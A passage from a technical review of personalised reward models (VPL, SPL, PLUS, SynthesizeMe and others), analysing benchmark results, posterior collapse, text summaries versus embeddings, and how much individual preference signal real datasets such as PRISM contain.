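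The guidance loss result was different for the smaller model. Removing the loss from the full method lowered accuracy on four types from 61.56% to 58.53%, even though the share of active units fell only from 82% to 79%. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the full method still scored 61.41%, but without the new decoder it scored 58.08%, again with about 80% of units active. Removing either component took away much of the embedding's benefit while leaving most of its units active.

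SPL adds less than 1% to training time on the larger model, but its advantage depends on having enough data about each user. With two to four pairs per user, it scored 58.12%, only 1.2 points above a single reward model.

### Why VPL's scores differ between papers

SPL's 62.21% on four types isn't directly comparable to the 61.49% that VPL achieved in its original tests with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The results for single reward models show that the two papers' scores are on different scales. The table also includes the test by Nam and colleagues in which VPL made almost no difference.

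| Test | Single reward model | VPL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2, two types | 49.84% | 74.75% | +24.9 |
| Poddar and colleagues, Llama 2, two types | 47.17% | 76.41% | +29.2 |
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2, four types | 53.48% | 61.49% | +8.0 |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1, two types | 62.59% | 62.66% | +0.1 |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1, four types | 57.40% | 57.14% | −0.3 |
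| Nam and colleagues, UltraFeedback users | 58.1% | 58.4% | +0.3 |

A better language model can't explain the first column. If two equally common types agree on a share a of the pairs, even the most capable single reward model can score at most

a + (1 − a) / 2 = (1 + a) / 2.

A score of 62.59% requires a to be at least 25%. Unless one type was more common in the test data, the two-type dataset that Kim and Kim used must therefore contain many pairs on which the types agree. Poddar and colleagues had removed such pairs. The dataset sizes also suggest this difference. In the original version, each type has about 4,000 pairs in the two-type data and 7,500 in the four-type data because the filters differ. In the later version, each type has the same number of samples in both datasets, since the four-type dataset is exactly twice as large.

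Including pairs on which users agree makes the test more realistic, but it also reduces how much the decoder gains from using the embedding. In the original two-type data, every prediction requires the embedding. By the same rough calculation as before, raising accuracy from 50% to 75% lowers the loss by about 0.13, over six times the benefit of SPL's five-point gain on four types. Adding pairs that don't require the embedding lets the decoder learn more without it, which could make collapse more likely. The lack of a KL penalty in the original UF-P tests and the larger pool of questions in the GPT-2 tests may also have helped prevent collapse. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

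A new method's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a single reward model trained and tested on the same data. By that measure, VPL gained 8.0 points on the original four-type data and SPL gained 4.8 on the later version, but VPL may have had more room to improve. An oracle would show how much room there was. In the tests by Nam and colleagues, which included one, VPL missed almost all of the possible gain. Kim and Kim didn't include an oracle, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain SPL achieved.

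### Training failures in control tasks

VPL has also had trouble outside language tasks. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks in which users compare two recordings of behaviour. In the simplest kitchen task, for example, one user wants the robot to open the microwave and another wants it to move the kettle. VPL was less accurate than a single reward model in five of six tasks, although some of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

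The researchers' own method, P3L, finds a few directions along which chosen and rejected recordings differ, then estimates a new user's weight on each, much like the reward models with short lists of weights. In the simplest kitchen task, VPL scored 50.4%, while the version of P3L that was also trained with information about which user made each choice scored 100%. The users' choices must therefore have contained enough information to tell them apart.

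VPL's results for the two kitchen users suggest that its reward model couldn't distinguish between them. Its accuracy averaged 63% for one user and 38% for the other, with a standard deviation of almost 40 points between runs for each. But the average over both users stayed close to 50%, so the model seems to have favoured one user's task in some runs and the other user's task in the rest.

Kalra and colleagues also report posterior collapse in the harder kitchen task and in a task with a simulated humanoid robot, but they describe a different fault, in which the encoder's means became "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Training can't work with undefined values, and the remedies in SPL don't fix this problem because they are designed for an encoder that outputs valid numbers but ignores the user's choices.

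The researchers got training to run by giving the encoder fewer comparisons at a time. In the kitchen, they cut the number from 30 to 20. For the humanoid, training failed with 25 and with five, so they used one. P3L used 250 comparisons to estimate each humanoid user's weights. A single answer can't provide the 2.3 bits needed to tell the five humanoid users apart, so VPL's encoder couldn't have identified them reliably from its input.

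## Whether text summaries keep what embeddings lose

Like an embedding, a written summary compresses the user's history, and the model that produces it has to learn what to keep. The main evidence that text does better than an embedding comes from PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization). Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with VPL, an oracle, and a reward model that reads the user's full history. PLUS beat VPL by a wide margin in several tests. On the UltraFeedback users, however, the full-history model did little better than VPL, even though its input leaves nothing out.

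### How PLUS learns what to write

PLUS uses two language models. A summarizer with three billion parameters takes a user's past preference pairs and writes a summary of fewer than 50 words. A reward model with half a billion parameters takes the summary, a new prompt and a response, and returns a score r(response | z), where z is now the summary. The summarizer isn't given the new responses, so its summary has to be useful for questions that weren't in its input.

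VPL's encoder learns by gradient descent. A small change to any number in the embedding slightly changes the predicted probabilities, so the training program can calculate which way to adjust the encoder. Text doesn't allow this, because there is nothing a tiny step away from the word "cats" to try. Nam and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. If the user chose response A over response B, the summary earns the reward

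log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)),

which is the reward model's loss with the sign reversed. Suppose the user prefers cats, A is about cats and B is about dogs. If the summary mentions cats and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.95, the reward is −0.05. If the summary mentions only a liking for short answers, the probability stays at 0.5 and the reward is −0.69. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes summaries like the first one more likely. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward in advance, so the summarizer gets credit only for doing better than expected. A penalty also discourages the summarizer from moving far from the text that the original language model would have written.

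The reward model then trains on the same pairs with the new summaries, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the two models continue to alternate. In RLPF, by contrast, the predictor stayed fixed while the summarizer trained to improve its predictions. PLUS uses a learning rate 18 times higher for the reward model than for the summarizer, which should let the reward model adapt to the current summaries before they change much.

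This procedure increases the usable information in the summary z because it lowers the reward model's average loss given z. VPL trains its encoder on the same prediction loss plus a penalty, so the two methods have nearly the same objective. They differ in the form of z and in the models that produce and use it.

Training the summarizer and reward model together could give words meanings they don't have in ordinary English. If the summarizer wrote "balanced" for every user who values honesty, the reward model would learn to associate the word with honesty, and the summary would work like an embedding, as a code learned in training. Some evidence suggests this didn't happen, at least on PRISM. GPT-4o took no part in the training, yet the responses it wrote using PLUS summaries had a 72% win rate against its default responses. A more direct check would be to change "cats" to "dogs" in a summary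 and see whether the reward model's predictions reverse.

### The full history does little better than the embedding

The UltraFeedback tests use two or four types of simulated user, each caring about a different quality. Nam and colleagues gave each method two to four of the user's past preference pairs. The table's two-type results are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations. The four-type results come from single runs in the first version of the paper.

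| What the reward model receives about the user | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single reward model) | 58.1% ± 0.3 | 52.7% |
| Embedding (VPL) | 58.4% ± 0.3 | 55.3% |
| Full history | 59.6% ± 0.7 | 57.3% |
| Summary from an untrained summarizer | 59.9% ± 0.2 | 56.4% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% ± 1.1 | 61.8% |
| The user's true type (oracle) | 69.0% ± 0.3 | 71.4% |

The published version puts the oracle at 69.1% on two types and 70.6% on four, and PLUS at 62.1% on four.

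VPL's main difficulty seems to be working out from a few examples what kind of user made those choices, and a longer embedding wouldn't make that easier. A reward model with the user's whole history in its input gained only 1.2 points on two types and mostly failed to use the information. If the main problem were that 512 numbers can't hold the history, that model should have done much better.

Summarizing the history as text wasn't enough either. A reward model trained on summaries from the untrained summarizer, which is the same language model without reinforcement learning, did no better than one trained on full histories. Nearly all of PLUS's advantage on two types, 9.5 points, came from training the summarizer.

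In the Pets test, untrained text summaries lost some information that VPL's embedding kept. One summary described a user who seemed to value "affectionate and playful qualities in pets", which fits both people who like dogs and people who like cats. Another recorded a preference for short, factual information and didn't mention animals at all. Reward models with these summaries reached 96.2% on Pets, while VPL reached 100%.

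### Why PLUS matches the oracle on two types

PLUS did as well on two user types as a reward model that is given each user's true type, so its summaries must have identified nearly every user's type correctly. The users' histories don't seem to contain enough information to do that.

Even with the true type, the reward model gets about three new pairs in ten wrong, because the text often doesn't make clear which response has the higher rating for honesty or helpfulness. Past pairs are presumably about as hard to judge as new ones. Suppose a reader judges each past pair with the oracle's accuracy of 69% and has three pairs to go on. If it goes with the majority, it identifies the right type for

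0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 ≈ 0.77

of users. The best case is that 38% of pairs are perfectly clear, the reader knows which ones they are, and the rest are coin tosses. It would then identify 88% of users.

Misidentifying a user lowers accuracy about as much as identifying one correctly raises it, so a reader that identifies a share p of users gains roughly 2p − 1 of the oracle's 11-point advantage over the single reward model. Accuracy would be about 64% with p = 0.77 and between 66% and 67% with p = 0.88. PLUS reached 69.4%. By the same formula, the accuracy of the reward model with the full history corresponds to identifying 57% of users, when guessing would identify half.

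One explanation is that the summarizer memorised which survey answer belongs to which user type. It could have done this, as VPL's encoder could, if Nam's group kept the fixed pool of questions that Poddar and colleagues used. An untrained summarizer couldn't, which would fit its much lower score. However, the reward model with the full history could also have memorised the answers, but it didn't.

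Testing PLUS on histories made of questions that never appeared in training would check this. If its accuracy fell to about 65%, the summaries would still be useful, but the match with the oracle would be due to the dataset.

### Why PLUS falls short on four types

With four user types, PLUS scored 8.5 points below the oracle in the published results. Its summaries must often have left out the user's type or given the wrong one. The length limit can't explain the gap, since naming the type takes a single word. The reward model can clearly use the type when it is given as text, because the oracle receives it as one short sentence.

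Some of the gap may come from the histories. Two past pairs can identify one of four types only if the answers divide the types in the right way. Suppose that every pair divides the four types two against two, and that each of the three possible divisions is equally common. In a third of two-pair histories, both pairs make the same division, leaving two possible types. With four pairs, this happens in only one of 27 histories. A pair that separates one type from the other three usually gives less information, and unclear ratings make the type even harder to identify. The oracle is given the type, so its lead over PLUS includes both what the summarizer missed and what the history didn't contain.

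In another test, Nam and colleagues named the four qualities in the summarizer's instructions and asked it to identify the one that mattered most to the user. This raised accuracy to only 62.7% on four types, and to 70.25% on two. Not knowing which qualities to look for was therefore a small part of the problem.

PLUS's share of the possible gain depends on the baseline. It closed about half the gap between the single reward model's 52.7% and the oracle's 71.4%. But a model that predicts how much users' ratings vary, without any information about the individual, scored 56.2%, and PLUS closed only 37% of the gap between that score and the oracle's. The same baseline also casts doubt on the smaller gains in the table, because VPL scored slightly lower than this model, which can't personalise, and the untrained summaries scored about the same.

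### Larger reward models

A reward model with half a billion parameters may be too weak to learn from long examples. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with three-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families, using the same model as both summarizer and reward model.

| | Qwen, two types | Qwen, four types | Llama, two types | Llama, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.75% | 56.25% | 57.40% | 56.35% |
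| VPL | 57.15% | 58.10% | 59.40% | 57.45% |
| Full history | 59.30% | 59.10% | 59.40% | 57.70% |
| Untrained summary | 59.65% | 58.75% | 59.35% | 57.90% |
| PLUS | 69.85% | 62.45% | 66.90% | 62.80% |
| Oracle | 68.95% | 73.05% | 67.95% | 73.80% |

Making the full-history reward model six times larger did not improve its score on two types. With Llama, it tied exactly with VPL. These models are still very small by current standards, and a frontier model might infer far more from the same few pairs. Within this range of sizes, though, neither the size of the reward model nor the compression of the history explains the low scores.

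On four types, the larger Qwen model raised the oracle's score more than it raised PLUS's, so the gap grew to 10.6 points. Evidently, a larger model can't make up for a summary that describes the wrong quality.

### From cats and dogs to birds and rabbits

The result most favorable to text comes from the test in which models trained on cats and dogs predicted the choices of users who prefer birds or rabbits. The test had 200 examples, and the models saw three past pairs from each new user. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

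| | Cats and dogs | Birds and rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 100% ± 0 | 44.8% ± 4.0 |
| Full history | 100% ± 0 | 72.5% ± 3.1 |
| Untrained summary | 96.2% ± 1.6 | 85.8% ± 4.0 |
| PLUS | 99.8% ± 0.2 | 93.7% ± 4.0 |
| Oracle | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 |

The oracle's result helps explain the others. In training, its reward model received only sentences of the form "This user prefers cats over dogs". It had never had to act on a preference for rabbits, but it made no errors when the animals changed. It must have learned a rule like "give a higher score to the response about the animal the user prefers". Its original training on ordinary text had already taught it to connect the word "rabbits" in one passage with a description of rabbits in another, so the rule worked for the new animals without further training.

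VPL's decoder has no such link. The embedding's numbers had no meaning before training, and the preference data gave them meaning only for cats and dogs. Even if the encoder gave people who like rabbits a distinct embedding, the decoder would not have learned how to use it.

This weakness comes from learning coordinates from two animals, and it needn't affect every embedding. A system could instead represent each user by the average difference between the vectors of their chosen and rejected responses, and score a new response by its inner product with that average. The embedding of someone who had chosen rabbits over birds would then point towards responses about rabbits, even if no user in training had liked rabbits. PAL's ideal points work similarly, because users and responses share one space. Training VPL on hundreds of different preferences might also teach it a more general rule.

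The full history also contains the words "birds" and "rabbits", but accuracy fell to 72.5%. Nam and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on raw histories tends to memorise which users have which preferences. A summary removes much of the detail that makes this possible and leaves a sentence similar to the one the oracle receives.

Before any reinforcement learning, the summaries already beat VPL by 41 points. PLUS added another eight, though this gain is less certain because results varied between runs. The pretrained summarizer could already describe a preference for rabbits. Since the oracle's reward model made no errors, PLUS's remaining errors probably came from the summaries rather than from how the reward model used them.

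The new test is also close to the old one. The prompt is the same, the responses are still short descriptions of pets, and the user still prefers one animal to another. The new test therefore doesn't show whether a summarizer trained on users who differ in how much they value honesty would capture a new user's liking for jokes.

### An unequal comparison

PLUS and VPL differ in much more than whether z is text. PLUS's summarizer is a pretrained language model with three billion parameters that reads the full text of the past pairs, while VPL's encoder is a small network trained from scratch that reads one precomputed vector per response. The summarizer also receives written instructions, which for UltraFeedback are to consider what the user liked about the chosen responses and to ignore the topics of specific conversations. VPL's encoder has to learn to do this from the data. PLUS used four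 GPUs for training, or six for the four-type data, while VPL used one.

PLUS and VPL also add the user's information at different points. PLUS puts the summary at the start of the reward model's input, so every layer can relate it to the response. VPL first reduces the response to a single vector, which the decoder then combines with the user embedding. A developer could also put an embedding at the start of the input, as an extra token.

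VPL may not have produced a working embedding. On two types, it scored 0.3 points above the single reward model, and Kim and Kim found a similar result when the embedding collapsed or carried nothing useful. The comparison would then be between text and no information about the user. The short histories probably mattered more than poor tuning, because Nam's group tried several learning rates and batch sizes for VPL. Poddar and colleagues usually gave VPL eight pairs, and even SPL, which fixes the collapse, gained little with only two to four.

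SPL's 62.2% on four types and PLUS's 62.1% are not directly comparable. The single reward model scored 57.4% in one paper and 52.7% in the other, so the datasets must differ. SPL also had up to eight pairs per user.

PLUS's success is evidence against the idea that the embedding is too small. At one bit per character, a 50-word summary contains about 275 bits. A 512-number embedding would hold about 600 bits at the earlier estimate of 1.2 bits per number, enough for two such summaries. At the 0.4 bits per number of Pythia-410M, which is closer in size to the reward model, it would hold about 200 bits, or most of one summary. The useful part of a summary is far shorter than that, so an embedding has room for whatever PLUS keeps about an UltraFeedback user.

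A fair comparison would give the same three-billion-parameter model the same history and train it on the same loss, once to write a summary and once to output a vector that the reward model takes as an extra token. The vector version should be easier to train because gradients can pass through the vector. If the summary version still performed better, the advantage would come from using text rather than from a larger encoder.

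The closest published test is in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper about training personalised reward models at test time. The paper compares PLUS, VPL and SPL on the same reward models, using the original code and each paper's tuning guidelines, across the two UltraFeedback tests and PersonalLLM. With a half-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, PLUS and SPL scored within a point of each other on every benchmark, and PLUS beat VPL by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

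This weakens the case for text, but it isn't strong evidence for embeddings. None of the three methods scored above 59%, and on two of the benchmarks all of them were within three points of chance, so they can't be ranked with much confidence. PLUS also fell at least ten points short of its original result on two types, perhaps because the two teams built the dataset differently or because the reinforcement learning is hard to reproduce. The encoders were also still unequal. SPL's is far smaller than PLUS's summarizer, and keeping up with it would be impressive if the scores were higher.

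Research on recommender systems offers another approach, making the vector from the text. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains a language model to write a profile of each user, rewarding it for how well the profile alone predicts what the user will do next and for how close the profile's embedding is to that of the item the user chooses next. The profiles then serve as training data for the embedding model. The resulting user representations worked well for recommendation and personalised question answering, so a vector can keep at least some of what a language model finds in a user's history. Encoding each PLUS summary as one vector and retraining the reward model to use it would test the effect of the vector's size separately from the summarizer's skill.

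Text and embeddings may also keep different things. *Textual User Taste* (2026), also about a recommender system, compared written taste profiles with embeddings of users' behaviour. The similarity between pairs of users in one representation had a correlation of only 0.286 with their similarity in the other, and the two representations had 17.5% of a user's five nearest neighbours in common. These figures show how differently the two arrange users, not how much information each contains. But using both together improved recommendations, so each must have held something the system couldn't get from the other.

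### How the claim about compression spread

Several papers have repeated, with increasing confidence, the view that one vector can't hold a user's preferences. This view goes back to *vec2text with Round-Trip Translations*, a Google Brain study on reproducing sentences from single vectors, which included no users or preferences.

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues noted earlier findings that compressing information through a single embedding layer can harm a language model's performance. They reported that their method, VPL, compressed users' preferences "without sacrificing reward model performance". They credited the model's design and a form of data augmentation in which each training example appears four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's past choices.

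In 2025 Nam and colleagues cited the same study for the opposite purpose, to support the statement that compressing text into one vector without losing performance can be challenging. They hypothesized that this explained VPL's weak results. Two of them, Yanming Wan and Natasha Jaques, had also worked on VPL. The 2025 experiments give good reason to doubt VPL, but the hypothesis fits poorly with the finding that using the full history worked hardly better than VPL.

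Kim and Kim cited the PLUS paper in 2026, saying it "indicates" that compressing rich textual preference data into a single embedding "remains highly challenging". This turned a hypothesis about one model's low scores into a finding about embeddings in general. They also name the difficulty of compression as one cause of posterior collapse. But in their own experiments, SPL's embedding had 1,024 numbers, as many as VPL's, and predicted the choices of four types of user about five points more accurately.

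## How much individual signal real preference data contain

In the UltraFeedback tests, each simulated user's type determines all of their choices. Real people, however, often agree with one another, choose carelessly and change their minds. If a real person's embedding barely improves a reward model's predictions, the encoder may have lost information about that person's tastes, or their preference history may have contained little to begin with.

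### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

According to *EpiPersona* (2026), PRISM and Chatbot Arena are among the few public datasets with several choices from each person. The Chatbot Arena dataset holds 33,000 comparisons from the website now called Arena. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) turned parts of both datasets into a test called PersonalRewardBench.

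They first dropped everyone with fewer than five preference pairs, which left 1,004 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users. GPT-4o-mini then removed material on which reasonable people would hardly disagree, such as a request to sort seven numbers. Finally, five language models judged each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which all five agreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of 7 pairs, and about 720 PRISM users with a median of 22.

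Language models may disagree about a pair because the choice depends on taste or because the two responses are about equally good. In the second case, the user's own choice may be close to random. The last filter therefore probably increases the share of noisy choices as well as the share of personal ones.

A PRISM user's 22 pairs also contain less information than 22 independent choices would. When a participant rated several answers to one prompt, Ryan's group made a pair from every two whose ratings were far enough apart. Four answers can give six pairs, but there are only 24 ways to rank four answers, so those pairs carry at most 4.6 bits, compared with six bits for six independent choices. A typical user's pairs also come from only five conversations.

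The first half of each user's history is used for training, the next fifth for validation, and the rest for testing. A typical Chatbot Arena user therefore provides three or four pairs for training and about two for testing. Requiring more pairs per user leaves very few users. *PerSPL* (2026) uses only active Chatbot Arena users and has 38 of them. The 19 users in training have 25 labelled pairs each, and the 19 new users have 12 each.

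### PLUS on PRISM

After PLUS's written summaries beat VPL's embeddings on simulated users, Nam and colleagues trained both methods, and several alternatives, on data from 1,000 PRISM participants. Each reward model had half a billion parameters, and the methods that learn from past choices received three of the user's earlier examples. The table shows accuracy on new conversations, first for people in the training data and then for 308 others.

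| What the reward model receives about the user | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single reward model) | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Nothing, but it also predicts how much ratings vary | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Embedding (VPL) | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past examples in full | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summary from an untrained summarizer | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Summary from PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| The user's ratings of what matters in an AI model | 62.6% | 62.3% |

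The test set had 1,000 pairs, so PLUS's lead of 3.1 points over the single reward model amounts to 31 pairs. If the two models disagreed on 300 pairs, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 34 pairs. PLUS's lead over the best model without user information is only 11 pairs.

For new users, the two models without user information did best, ahead of PLUS. Nam et al. attribute this to the dataset being small relative to the variety of its users. PLUS received three examples from each user, known or new, but it had also trained on the known users' other conversations, so part of its advantage with them may come from memorising them.

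The last row is a poor substitute for an oracle. Knowing that someone rates factuality at 100 and creativity at 77 doesn't tell us which of two factual answers they would choose, and PRISM participants' ratings only weakly matched the reasons they later gave. PRISM therefore has no measured ceiling on accuracy, so we can't tell how much accuracy VPL missed.

Nam's group also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to predict PRISM users' choices. For the new users, GPT-4.1 was right 74.35% of the time both without any information about the user and with a PLUS summary. If these pairs were about as hard as those in the table, many of the smaller models' errors came from misjudging the responses rather than the users.

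GPT-4o improved with the summaries, from 65.9% to 72.1% for new users and from 52.2% to 73% on controversial subjects. But many PLUS summaries describe a liking for detailed, balanced explanations, which may be common among PRISM participants, so a summary could help GPT-4o by describing the typical participant rather than the individual user. Giving GPT-4o another user's summary would test this.

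### Personas that a language model writes and checks

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan's group tested on PersonalRewardBench, gives a language model a written description of the user, called a persona, without training the model. The model first guesses which response the user chose in each of several past pairs and explains each guess. The method keeps the explanations that led to correct guesses. After ten rounds on random selections of pairs, it keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's choices in held-out pairs, and the model writes a persona from that set. The method then selects some of the user's past pairs in a similar way and adds them to the prompt with the persona.

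With so few pairs, the check can't filter out much. If all ten rounds did no better than guessing and a user had two pairs for checking, there would be a 94% chance that at least one round predicted both correctly. With four pairs, about what a typical PRISM user has, the chance of at least one round predicting them all would still be 48%.

Ryan's group also compared the personas with what PRISM participants said they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona and statement came from the same person. It found a strong match for 56% of the personas written by a 70-billion-parameter model, but also for 46% to 47% of personas paired with a random user's statement. The personas contain some information about the individual, but most of their content would fit other users nearly as well.

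The table gives accuracy for three sizes of Llama model. The SynthesizeMe row shows the best of several versions in each column.

| | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no user information | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Prompted model with SynthesizeMe | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
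| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | – | 56.7% | 54.9% | – |
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | – | 60.6% | 56.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.5% |
| The same, with personas | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 69.0% | 67.3% | 72.2% |

On PRISM, VPL beat the prompted personas with both the 3B and the 8B model. This doesn't show that an embedding keeps more about a user than a persona does, because VPL, unlike the prompted models, was trained on other PRISM users' choices and could have learned what PRISM participants generally like.

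The fine-tuned reward model without user information beat them both. It had more training data than VPL because it could learn from the unfiltered datasets, which include people with too few pairs for personalisation. It trained on 43,532 pairs from PRISM and 23,025 from Chatbot Arena, while PersonalRewardBench has 16,705 and 1,338 in total. Its lead therefore shows that tens of thousands of extra choices by other people can help more than a description of the user, but it doesn't prove that personalisation is useless.

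The last two rows make a fairer comparison, because the models are the same size and were trained on the same pairs. Adding personas changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.5 points on PRISM, where the 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.7 points either way. On Chatbot Arena, the intervals extend more than five points either way. The percentages there are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, so the largest model's gain of 0.7 points would be two pairs. A test of this size could easily miss a real benefit of two or three points.

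More data about a user seemed to help on Chatbot Arena. With the 70B model, SynthesizeMe's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra past choice, between two and 15 choices. However, only users with at least 15 choices could appear at the upper end, so the mix of users changed along with the amount of data. There was no such trend on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that extra pairs from a PRISM user mostly continue the same few conversations.

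### How often people repeat their own choices

Even a perfect reward model can't predict choices that people make partly at random. Researchers can measure this randomness by asking the same person the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study where 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of the pairs. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

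A ceiling on accuracy follows from this figure. Suppose that a person has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability q, independently each time. Two judgements of the pair then agree with probability

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

If every pair is equally hard, an agreement of 68% gives q = 0.8, so a model that always predicted the person's usual choice would be right 80% of the time. At the other extreme, the person is certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Agreement is again 68%, but the best possible accuracy is only 68%. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give a best possible accuracy between 68% and 80%.

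The ceiling in this study is therefore between 68% and 80%, if the measured agreement is accurate. With 75 pairs, the 95% interval for agreement is roughly 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the pairs come from only ten people. Agreement would be higher if people remembered their first choice, and lower if they had really changed their minds. PRISM uses different pairs, so its ceiling could be higher or lower.

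Noise also shrinks the measured difference between two models. Suppose that a fraction e of the recorded choices, scattered at random, differ from the user's usual choice. A model that predicts the usual choice with accuracy A then has a measured accuracy of

½ + (1 − 2e)(A − ½).

With e = 0.2, an improvement from 60% to 70% would appear as one from 56% to 62%. Many of the gaps in the PRISM tables could be larger in reality, but distinguishing them from chance would require more pairs.

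A model trained on many people's choices can tolerate a good deal of noise. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that reversing 10% of the labels in a standard preference dataset lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Even with 30% reversed, accuracy stayed above 61%. Random errors largely cancel over a large dataset, but an encoder that sees only three of a user's choices has too few for errors to cancel reliably. At e = 0.2, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three is misleading.

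Asking people for their reasons may not solve the problem. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and were then asked to justify their choice, but on some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many cited details of the rejected response to explain why they had picked it. A system that treats such comments as evidence of taste would learn the opposite of what the person chose.

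Repeating a question can also show what kind of inconsistency a person's answers contain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that people who change their answer over time may have had no real opinion, while those who change it when the order of the two responses is swapped may not have been doing the task carefully. A larger embedding would not fix either kind of inconsistency.

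### Replacing a user's data with someone else's

If a model has learned something about an individual, it should predict that person's choices worse when given another person's data. Comparing it with a single reward model for all users is less informative, because the two models may differ in training data or in how well they judge responses in general.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran this test with a linear reward model similar to LoRe. It splits each user's weights into two parts,

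w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's own deviation from it. Setting every δ_u to zero after training turns the model into a single reward model and shows how much the personal part contributed.

The researchers used PRISM and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with 15,000 participants from five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each, about ten times as many as a PRISM user has in PersonalRewardBench. On both datasets, replacing a user's weights with those of another randomly chosen user made practically no difference to accuracy. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and the result was the same for people with more than 250 pairs. For new users, fitting a personal part to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared weights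 alone.

The method can find individual preferences when they are strong. On simulated users with opposing tastes, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. The researchers also added an artificial preference to the numerical features of PRISM's responses, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of pairs per user. A lack of data therefore can't explain why the method found no preferences that strong in the original PRISM data.

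Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker preferences could still exist. The features they used come from a frozen reward model trained on general preferences, and that model may have discarded details that matter to only a few people. A linear model would also miss any preference that isn't a weighted sum of those features.

Bose and colleagues reported a ten-point gain for LoRe on new PRISM users, but Eldagla's group could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies. LoRe's developers told the group that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected those accuracies, so the gain is no longer good evidence of individual signal in PRISM.

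*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found a small individual signal. It gave language models examples from one annotator and had them predict that annotator's other labels. With eight examples, accuracy was 50.1% on harmlessness and 52.5% on helpfulness, compared with 46.0% and 48.3% when the examples came from another annotator. There were more than two possible labels, so 50% is not chance. For harmlessness, the advantage of using the annotator's own examples was absent with one example and grew as the models received more.

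On items where most of the three annotators agreed, the majority label matched an individual annotator's label 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. These figures overstate how well consensus predicts an individual's label, because each annotator's own label counts towards the majority. Still, the models could have gained far more from learning how people generally judge responses than from learning one annotator's habits.

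### Personal preferences built into the responses

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a preference into each pair of responses, which avoids the uncertainty about whether one exists. Their 2,830 questions each come from a different person, with a list of points that would make an answer satisfying for that person. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to cover the points and another to avoid them. Human raters gave the first kind between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for covering the points, and the second about 1.5.

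Without any information about the user, the best model scored between 72.4% and 75.9% across three subject areas. That is well above chance, partly because some of the points would please nearly anyone. The rejected responses also had somewhat lower general helpfulness ratings (4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones). An oracle that received the list of points scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

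Adding a profile made of ten of the user's earlier posts to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. An ideal model could have ignored the profile, so the drop can't come from missing information. The models had learned to score a response to a prompt, and the old posts were unfamiliar and distracting input.

Training reward models with profiles gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy on the lifestyle questions.

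| | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.2% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| PAL | 56.9% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe | 70.1% | 67.6% | 58.3% | 58.7% |

With the 8B model, profiles helped in 12 of 15 comparisons across methods and subjects. But the highest score in the table, 71.2%, comes from a 3B model without profiles. Ma and colleagues had to adapt VPL and PAL heavily because the benchmark has only one question per person, so these figures are weak evidence of how those methods handle a history of choices.

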